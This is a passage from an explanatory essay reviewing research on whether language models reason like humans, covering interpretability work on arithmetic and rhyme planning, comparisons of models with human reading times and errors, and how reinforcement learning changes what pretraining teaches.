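with a cosine and a sine for each of four periods, T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that turns this list into the network's own internal values. Each cosine and sine together give a position on a dial that goes round once every T numbers. To add 59 to 36, the network in effect turns each dial on by 59 places:

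| Places on the dial | Position for 36 | Position for 59 | Position for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the network were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are on opposite sides of the first dial, so combining the dials makes it much easier to tell 95 from 94 or 96.

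To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's values for the first number with a reconstruction from the formula. The reconstruction has only nine terms, but it boosted the right answer about 86% as much as the original values did. A polynomial with the same number of terms boosted it 37% as much. Removing the dials and the linear term from the network's values damaged its addition roughly as much as removing all of those values.

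When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring them to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then encode the sum as positions on several circles, and neurons in later layers turn these positions into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which people do not normally use to add numbers.

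A slightly earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), found something that looked much less orderly. It also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its main example is 226 − 68. One neuron in the smaller Llama model responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of many answers, and the model answers 158 because so many neurons make that answer more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

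Researchers tested a rule's effect by disabling all the neurons that followed it. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell no further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Rules can fail to fire when they should, or support the right answer too weakly. Having too few rules did not cause the model's errors, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right.

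Nikankin and colleagues also looked at versions of Pythia saved at different points in its training, and found no sign that it began with a human method and replaced it later. In every version from the earliest that was good at arithmetic onward, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to even sums follows a rule of thumb, but its response also marks the sum's position on the dial with two places. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the dial. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other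 neurons in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%. At least in this model, many of the rules of thumb seem to be parts of a fairly systematic calculation.

The periods suggest that human notation shaped the method, since people write numbers in base ten. One question in the post on LLM cognition is whether a model trained on an alien civilisation's internet would think like the aliens or like a model trained on human text. For addition, a reasonable guess is that the model would still have dials, but with periods that depend on how the aliens write numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives this guess some support, as it finds periodic number representations in many different language models. It also finds that these representations are not inevitable, since the tokenizer determines whether they appear in models trained only on addition.

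### Months, stories and code

Feucht and colleagues mainly studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and might have found the answer by moving six places round. When the researchers copied the relevant internal values from this question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

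The model can also compute the correct sum but fail to name the correct month. It failed to say which month is twenty months after October, but when the researchers copied the values it had computed into an addition problem, the result was often 30, which is 20 plus 10 for October. Across questions about months, including ones the model got wrong, the copied values produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time.

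To find the month six months after August, a person might well turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and subtract 12 to get 2, or February. The model's steps therefore look human, but it does the addition with the same dials it uses for any other sum. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the model turns 14 into February. It is also unclear whether the model learned these steps from people. Once it has neurons that add, reusing them for months may be easier than learning a separate method.

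The same core neurons also handle arithmetic written in different formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three base Llama models on the same calculations written as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' values from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of such failures in addition and subtraction.

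The corrections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the copied values may already have contained the answer. The overlap between the neurons is more informative. The models finish all three versions of a problem with largely the same neurons, whereas a person might picture the apples in a word problem or work through the lines of a program.

### A carry that is not a whole number

Llama reads any number up to 999 as a single token, so it can add small numbers without dealing with their digits separately. Qwen3-4B reads and writes one digit at a time, from left to right. When it adds long numbers, it has to compute the carry into each column before it writes the columns to the right. The school method avoids this by starting on the right.

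Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its internal values at each digit of the answer. They explain its errors with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding this down gives the correct carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

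According to Wen and colleagues, the network holds a noisy estimate of 1.51 and then rounds it down. If so, errors should be common when the carry potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The network's mistakes followed this pattern fairly closely, with an estimated noise of about 0.05. With that much noise, the network would almost never get the carry wrong at 1.51 but would get it wrong about a third of the time at 1.02. The researchers could also change the digit the network wrote by shifting its internal values toward a higher or lower carry, and a smaller shift was enough when the carry potential was near a whole number.

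Most of the errors came from the carry. When the researchers combined the column sum that a probe read from the network with the true carry, they got 96.0% of digits right. When they combined the true column sum with the network's own carry, they got only 90.5% right. People make carrying mistakes too, but on paper they carry whole numbers, while the network's carry can be a value such as 1.02.

Networks can learn a more conventional carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network trained on multiplication problems with an extra space before each digit of the answer. The network learned to represent the incoming carry at that space. The paper suggests that large pretrained models don't do this because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

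### A capital city and a rhyme

Two of the examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like human thinking. In the first, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The attribution graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

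The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, which works alongside the two steps. Most people who know the answer could probably get it either way, but this similarity is weak evidence that the network copies human reasoning, because there are few other ways to answer the question. A network that hasn't memorised the whole combination has to identify the state before it can find the capital, whatever it was trained on.

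Anthropic has since released open versions of its tools, and researchers have used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

In the second example, Claude writes a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active at the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line, so it doesn't wait until the end of that line to look for a rhyme. It then writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

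The planned word affects the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features help to produce "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. Suppressing them worked only at the line break, not at later words. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because the replacement model failed to capture some plans.

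Poets often choose a rhyme first too, but a finished poem doesn't show the order in which they chose the words. Claude is therefore unlikely to have learned this just by copying steps it saw written out. More plausibly, it learned to plan because knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" makes the earlier words easier to predict. This supports Kulveit's point that the simplest way to predict what people write is sometimes to do something similar to what they did.

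### What a predictor has to keep track of

A writer knows what she means to say next, but someone predicting her text has to work it out. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, describes this difference exactly. For example, a machine might print a 0, then a 1, then either digit with equal probability, and repeat these three steps forever. The machine only needs to store which step comes next, but someone who starts reading in the middle has to infer the step from the digits.

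If the first two digits are 01, they must be the machine's fixed 0 and 1, so the next digit is random and the one after it is certain to be 0. If the first two digits are 10, either one could be the random digit. The next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has only a 25% chance of being 0. A reader who remembered only the probabilities for the next digit could not tell 01 from 10, and would make worse predictions one digit later.

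The reader therefore needs a probability for each hidden step, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. After each new token x, the best possible reader updates the belief state η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the machine prints x while moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula is Bayes' rule, as in the answer-sheet example.

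With this machine, a reader soon becomes certain of the step. With other processes, the uncertainty never goes away, and longer texts keep producing new belief states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small network on such a process, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

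The network received only the tokens, not the hidden states. But when the researchers fitted a linear map from its 64 internal values to the triangle, the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which text, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

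Another test used a process that prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token, but the network still represented them differently. The distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Training the network to predict one token at a time had led it to keep information about tokens further ahead, much as Claude does when it writes a rhyme.

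The three-state process produces its text from one hidden state at a time, but predicting that text can require an unlimited number of belief states. This supports part of Yudkowsky's case, because a good predictor has to estimate what the author knows, which the author doesn't have to do. But human readers have to estimate this too, so this difference between predicting and writing isn't necessarily a difference between networks and people. Once a network has inferred what the author is doing, it could still continue the text by following the author's steps.

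These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, far fewer than human language would need. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the belief states it represents. They mention a hand-built network that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states in this simple linear form. Training therefore tends to produce the pattern they found, but perfect prediction does not require it.

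Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran a more realistic test by hiding a variable in ordinary-looking English. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed the model's internal values in one of eight directions. The direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million parameters on this text alone.

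A probe identified the active direction from the new network's values 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal reader who knew exactly how Gemma worked and how the direction changed would have reached 76.2%. Some of the probe's accuracy came from recognising the effect of each direction on the text. For a second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the probe's accuracy was 52% on the same documents. But only the first network arranged the eight directions in the right order around a ring, and the true order fitted its values better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

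The hidden variable affected each word only slightly, so tracking it could improve the network's predictions very little. The network learned to track it anyway, though less accurately than an ideal reader would. In real text, a writer's knowledge, mood or purpose can affect the wording much more, so tracking them can improve predictions more. Nobody can calculate what an ideal reader would believe about a human writer, so researchers can't yet measure how close a language model comes to that ideal.

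## Comparing models with people

Researchers have compared models with people on how well they predict text, how they read, what mistakes they make and how they work through problems. If models mostly copy human reasoning steps, they should often have difficulty with the same things as people and go wrong in the same places. But such similarities can also fit the view that models predict text by other means, because predicting what people write includes predicting their mistakes.

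### Guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the task language models are trained to do. Sixty paid participants read random web pages and guessed each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is over a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven participants who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

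The game handicaps people in several ways. Most players don't know how a tokenizer splits words, so they might expect "unhappiness" and not realise that the next token is "un". When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They could not tell whether it narrowed because split words no longer counted against people or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. Critics added that five hours is very little practice compared with what a professional Go player gets, and that a conscious guess may use only part of what the brain predicts while reading.

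Training also scores probabilities, not single guesses, but nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second game, the researchers therefore showed players two candidates and asked how likely one was compared with the other. If h(x) is the probability a player would give to token x, the probability of the true token y is

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

where the sum runs over every token, including y. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought "windows" half as likely as "roof" and "street" a quarter as likely. The player's probability for "roof" would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.57. The researchers estimated the full sum from a few likely tokens that GPT-2 small suggested. People again did worse than GPT-2 small, but part of the reason is probably that they are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

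People write much more coherently than GPT-2 but predict text less well. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to consider all the plausible ones and use any clue that helps to tell them apart. This supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The result also counts against the view that training on human text limits a model to human-level prediction, since a very small model from 2021 had apparently passed that level. But the game compares only scores, so the winning models could have been reading much as people do, with better memories.

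### Guessing the same words

Two predictors can be equally accurate and still predict different words. In a cloze test, people read the start of a sentence and type the next word. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared people's answers for 3,085 such openings with the predictions of Pythia models of different sizes. For the bee sentence, the top five predictions of a model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest". The top five from a model with 2.8 billion parameters instead included "colony" and a word fragment that was probably the start of "wasp".

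Larger models generally matched people better, and their predictions depended less on which words often occur side by side. Even so, when three quarters of people gave the same word, the best model gave it a probability of only about 0.25. Some of this gap may come from the test, because a model has to give some probability to "whole" in case the text continues with "a whole swarm", while people who can type only one word have little reason to choose "whole".

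Models that agree closely can reach their predictions differently. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, used the logit lens to read predictions from each layer of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. But in Pythia, the words that people chose gained probability gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa the probabilities changed sharply at the last layer. The contrast may partly reflect how the models store their vectors, which can distort what the logit lens shows. Still, if two networks can agree this closely while their predictions develop differently, agreement between a network and a person is weak evidence that they use the same method.

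### Reading times

Reading times can reveal predictions that people make without noticing. Researchers measure them by tracking readers' eyes, or by showing a text one word at a time and having readers press a key for the next word. They then compare the times with each word's surprisal:

s(w) = −log p(w | the words before it)

This is the pretraining loss for a single word, and people tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly.

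In early studies, the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisals fitted reading times. Around 2022, the relationship reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families on data from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the fit got worse as the models got larger. The larger models' surprisals for nouns and adjectives were too low to match the reading times, especially in names.

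The amount of training text seems to be a major cause of the mismatch between models and human readers. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh, 2023) found that most models of the sizes then in use fitted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and less well after more training. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) notes that an English-speaking child has typically encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A large model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't know where he was born.

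Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer wrote, and the writer may know facts that a typical reader doesn't, such as where Elvis was born. A model can therefore get better at predicting text while becoming less like a typical reader.

Oh and Linzen also attribute the mismatch between models' surprisals and people's reading times to models' short-term memory, which is far better than people's. When a passage appears twice in a text, models give the words of the second copy probabilities close to one. People speed up less than they would if they remembered the first copy word for word. People also struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", because they lose track of which animal ate the malt. "The old man the boat" is difficult because "man" turns out to be a verb. Models' surprisals underestimate how much such sentences slow people down. Limiting a model's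 access to earlier words usually makes its surprisals fit reading times better. In these cases, models seem to differ from people in how they keep track of a sentence, not just in which facts they know.

All of these comparisons used the predictions from a model's last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also calculated surprisal from the earlier layers of 21 models. With each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted the human data at least as well as smaller ones. Early layers best predicted fast responses, such as how long people first look at a word, while later layers best predicted slower ones, such as how long people take to choose between two possible next words. Early layers also use less context, which the researchers suggest resembles reading with a limited memory. In a later study, *Reader Proficiency Shapes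 Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), early layers fitted ordinary reading better and later layers fitted the difficulty of sentences with hard grammar.

The title of the study by Kuribayashi and colleagues goes further than its findings. The researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results, and a network with 48 layers has more chances to fit the data than one with 12. They partly answer this objection by showing that, on several sets of reading data, most internal layers in many large models score higher than the best last layer in the same model family. But even if the early layers resemble a human reader, the later ones turn their results into predictions that few readers could make.

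Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, measured how far through the network each prediction settles:

D = Σ vᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is that layer's position in the network, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If a word's surprisal in a four-layer network starts at 10, drops to 4 after the first layer and 3 after the second, then stays at 3, D is 0.16. If the surprisal instead stays at 10 for two layers, then drops to 9 and finally to 3, D is 0.84.

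Across eight collections of reading data and ten models, people read words with a high D more slowly than equally surprising words with a low D. D did not help predict reading times when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers or used untrained networks. The effect was small and varied between collections. Still, using D comes closer to comparing processes than using surprisal alone, because D depends on how the prediction develops. A shared method is only one possible explanation. Some words depend more on context, and these might take longer to process in any system that handles a sentence in stages.

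### Brain recordings

Researchers also compare models' internal values with human brain activity. They scan the brains of people reading or listening to a text, run a model on the same text, and fit a regression that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal values. These predictions have tended to be more accurate for larger models. Some researchers see the results of these studies as evidence that models represent meaning much as people do.

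Larger models also give the regression more internal values to use, so Kuribayashi and colleagues warn that comparisons between model sizes are unreliable. Riccio and Maturo describe a similar problem in studies that predict reading times from internal values, where untrained networks of the same size reproduced much of the fit.

Surprisal avoids this problem because it is a single number for each word. It helps predict the N400, an electrical signal in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is usually stronger when the word is unexpected. So brains and models are sensitive to some of the same features of a text, but may detect them by different means. These studies mostly concern how the brain processes language, so they provide little evidence about how people reason through a problem.

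### Mistakes that models share with people

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Many would accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models make similar mistakes, known as content effects. On three kinds of logic problem, the models did better when the logically correct answer was also believable.

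A model could make this mistake without judging whether the conclusion is true. People often write that roses are flowers, so a model that hasn't worked out the logic may assign the conclusion a high probability just because it is familiar. Familiarity may mislead people in a similar way, but the shared mistake alone doesn't show that it does.

*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, reports a stronger effect of this kind. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Although the decoding steps are the same for any message, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was likely text and only 13% of the time when it was unlikely.

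A good predictor that decodes unreliably should behave this way. Suppose the letters it has decoded fit an unusual word three times as well as a common one, but the common word is ten times as likely in that position. The odds are 10 to 3 in favour of the common word. Choosing that word will usually be right in ordinary text, but often wrong when an experimenter has written a strange message. Someone who decodes the message letter by letter on paper has much less reason to make this mistake.

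Models that reason at length depend less on the probability of the answer. In 2024, McCoy's group tested OpenAI's o1, an early model of this type, and found large improvements over earlier models. However, o1 was still more accurate when the answer was a likely string of text, and it tended to write more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

Other human-like errors appeared as models grew, then mostly disappeared in newer ones. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, who used the lily puzzle to test GPT-3, also tested smaller and newer OpenAI models. Up to GPT-3, larger models gave more of the tempting wrong answers that people give. ChatGPT mostly avoided them, in both its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions. The newer models usually wrote out their reasoning, but they remained accurate when the researchers prevented them from doing so.

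Models may make these human-like errors because they are trained to predict what people write. Suppose 60% of people who answer the lily puzzle in online discussions say 5 days. To minimise its loss on those discussions, a base model should give "5" a probability of 0.6, even if it could work out that the answer is 9. If the same puzzle appears in a textbook with an answer key, the model should give almost all the probability to "9". A good predictor therefore reproduces the error in contexts where people often make it, as Maia-2 did with beginners' blunders.

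Post-training that rewards correct answers makes a model behave more as if it were always completing an answer key. That may be part of why the errors disappeared in ChatGPT, though the newer models were also more capable overall. An experimenter could investigate whether a base model is predicting human mistakes by changing who appears to be answering. If the model says 5 days for a casual forum user but 9 for a mathematics teacher, it was probably predicting the forum user's mistake. If it says 5 for both, it may be unable to solve the puzzle, but it could still be failing for a different reason than a person would.

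### Newer models and everyday judgements

A few well-known puzzles are a narrow basis for comparing models with people. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, collected 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning, including questions about blame, other people's intentions and how objects move. They gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 and calculated R², a measure of how closely a model's average answers follow people's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The best score was 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on those with videos. Comparing two halves of the human participants with each other gave 0.93 and 0.92.

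Some of the gap might come from unreliable human data. To check, Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new participants to repeat 15 of the experiments. Their average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Larger models matched people better in these experiments, whereas their final surprisals had fitted reading times worse. Only 11 of the source experiments reported accuracy. In those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's answers tended to match people's better in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

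The two results are compatible. Readers are far from perfect at predicting the next word, so a model that gets better at it can become less like them. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments in which people perform nearly as well as possible, so a model that improves at them will usually become more like people. Neither change in similarity is strong evidence about the model's method.

Models' answers also varied less than people's. When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, it gave nearly the same answer each time, so they had to ask the models for the probability of each answer to compare the full range of responses. A base model trained on many people's writing should reproduce their disagreements, so post-training may cause much of this uniformity.

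### Comparing the reasoning

Researchers can compare a model's chain of thought with a person's reasoning, as well as comparing their answers. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the number of tokens a reasoning model wrote on seven kinds of problem with the time people took to solve the same problems. The model tended to write more on problems that took people longer, both within one kind of problem and between kinds.

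Harder problems usually take more work by any method. Adding ten numbers takes longer than adding two, whether one uses the school method or counts on one's fingers. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring a shared mechanism from the length of a chain of thought, partly because some of the written steps may not have contributed to the answer. They recommend tests on which competing explanations make different predictions. For example, with the school method, 36 + 59 should take longer than 34 + 55 because only the first sum requires carrying, while a method that never carries gives no such reason to expect a difference.

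In another 2025 study, Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues compared the structure of reasoning in more than 170,000 traces from models and 54 records of people thinking aloud. They looked for elements such as breaking a problem into parts or checking one's own progress. People organised their reasoning into more levels and monitored it more. Models more often went straight from one step to the next, especially on open-ended problems.

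These results suggest that models don't closely reproduce how people think aloud. The models' steps could still have come from human writing, because textbooks and published solutions leave out most of the false starts and changes of plan that people mention when thinking aloud. A model that learned from finished solutions would probably reason more directly than the people who wrote them.

People and models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested people and models on a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which button is different.

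Each button starts with a probability of 0.25 of being the special one. If button A shows red, its probability rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.375

If the button shows green, its probability falls to about 0.06. The best strategy is to keep pressing the available button with the highest probability, then choose whichever button has the highest probability at the end. This gives the right answer in 67.8% of games. People and the best models were each right in about 61%.

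Guiomar and colleagues separated mistakes in choosing which buttons to press from mistakes in interpreting the results. With extended reasoning, several models interpreted the results at least as well as people did. But every model was worse than people at choosing what to press, though for one setup the difference was not statistically significant. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor interpretation by 10.9 percentage points on average, and the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Long chains of thought therefore made the models more similar to people mainly in interpreting results, which a comparison of final scores alone would not have shown.

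### Predicting particular people

Developers can also train a model specifically to predict what people do. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that they fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

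Jeffrey Bowers and other critics argued that Centaur could predict people's choices without working as a human mind does. They found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test where people typically recall about seven. Oh and Linzen point out that a language model can look up every earlier token in a text, so its design doesn't make it forget as people do.

Centaur's breadth is still useful evidence. Shah and colleagues argue that a model's resemblance to people is less likely to be accidental if it extends across many related tasks, and they mention Centaur as an example. They also say a good fit to behaviour is not enough to identify the process behind it. This caution applies strongly to Centaur, because its developers trained it on the same kind of choices they later tested it on. Like the actress in Yudkowsky's analogy, it may reproduce people's limitations without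 having them.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, set a harder test using the work of 217 AI researchers. They gave models a researcher's earlier papers and asked them to reason about a problem from that researcher's latest topic. Because the topic was new, a model could not do well just by repeating the researcher's usual methods. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then compared the output with the researcher's reasoning in the introductions to the later papers and with habits of thought found in the earlier ones. It scored features such as how the researcher frames problems and which approaches they prefer or avoid from 1 to 5.

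Giving the models a researcher's earlier papers made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 for matching the researcher's way of framing problems without any papers and 3.02 with the earlier ones, while Qwen 3, another open model, scored 3.51 in both cases. Scores for avoiding approaches that the researcher had criticised rose slightly, from 3.20 to 3.32 for Llama and from 3.62 to 3.83 for Qwen. Giving the models other papers by the same researcher on the new topic raised the framing scores much more, to 3.55 for Llama and 4.07 for Qwen.

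The models therefore seem to have gained more from information about the topic than from examples of how the researcher thinks. They also picked up something specific to the researcher, since papers by a different researcher lowered the scores for framing problems to 2.74 for Llama and 3.28 for Qwen. But irrelevant text could have caused part of that drop.

This is a problem for the idea that a model can reproduce a particular person's thinking from a few examples, but the imitation view doesn't require that. A model could learn common human reasoning steps from millions of authors without being able to predict how one of them would approach a new subject. The test also relies on published introductions, which researchers write and revise after much of the work is done, often with help from colleagues, so these introductions may describe a much tidier line of thought than the one that led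 to the result.

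## What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote. Developers now add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which trains the model to produce correct answers, whether or not it uses the steps a person would take. A model could therefore begin with copied steps and gradually replace them. Alternatively, the training might only make the model use its best copied steps more reliably, in which case most of its ability would still come from human text.

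### How the training works

Developers start with problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or programming tasks with tests to pass. The model writes several attempts at each problem by ordinary sampling, often eight or sixteen. The checker then gives each attempt a 1 if its final answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal of the training as maximising

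J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a problem, y is an attempt sampled from the model with parameters θ, and r is the checker's verdict. J is therefore the model's average chance of solving a problem on the first attempt. Each update makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in incorrect ones less likely, and the model then makes new attempts.

GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at it. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The weight applies to every token in the attempt, including any false starts. If all eight attempts fail, the weights are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

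During reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it has no human text to copy. But it can only be rewarded for things it already does occasionally. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem has only a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

Some developers also subtract a penalty, β KL(π‖π₀), which grows as the model π moves away from the model π₀ that it started as. With this penalty, the best possible result has an exact form:

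π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

At the optimum with the penalty, every correct attempt becomes more likely by the same factor relative to the wrong ones. If the starting model wrote a correct schoolbook solution twice as often as a correct but odd one, the trained model would too. Reinforcement learning would then only select among solutions the starting model could already write. However, many developers leave the penalty out, and real training doesn't reach the optimum, so experiments are needed to find out whether anything new appears.

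### Byrnes's estimate

Steven Byrnes, who doubted that a frozen network could imitate a learner, argued in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) that when a language model of the time output some text, "blah", as part of a skilful plan, it did so 99% "because blah is a thing that humans would output under similar circumstances". He attributed the other 1% to post-training.

He supports the figure with a partly made-up example in which someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. He gives the probability of a correct proof after each stage of training. One way to compare the stages is to count each doubling of the probability as one bit, so a rise from p to q equals log₂(q/p) bits.

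| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Reinforcement learning from feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156.1 of the 164.4 bits, or 95%. That is less than Byrnes's 99%, but he called his numbers a guess, and 95% would still support his general claim if bits were a good measure of ability.

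But most of the 156 bits may come from learning to write well-formed text. An untrained network gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular ten-token text is 10⁻⁵⁰, so Byrnes's starting figure fits a proof about ten tokens long. For a proof of a thousand tokens, the figure would be 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and pretraining would supply 99.95% of the bits. Allowing for all the ways to word the same proof would change this very little. Pretraining's share grows with the length of the proof, even if the model has learned no more mathematics.

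A fairer starting point might be a model that writes fluent mathematical prose but can't tell whether its argument works. Suppose it would write a correct proof once in a million attempts. Pretraining then adds 10.0 bits by raising that rate to 0.1%, and post-training adds another 8.2, so pretraining's share falls to 55%. The one-in-a-million rate is as invented as Byrnes's numbers, but the example shows how much the result depends on the starting point.

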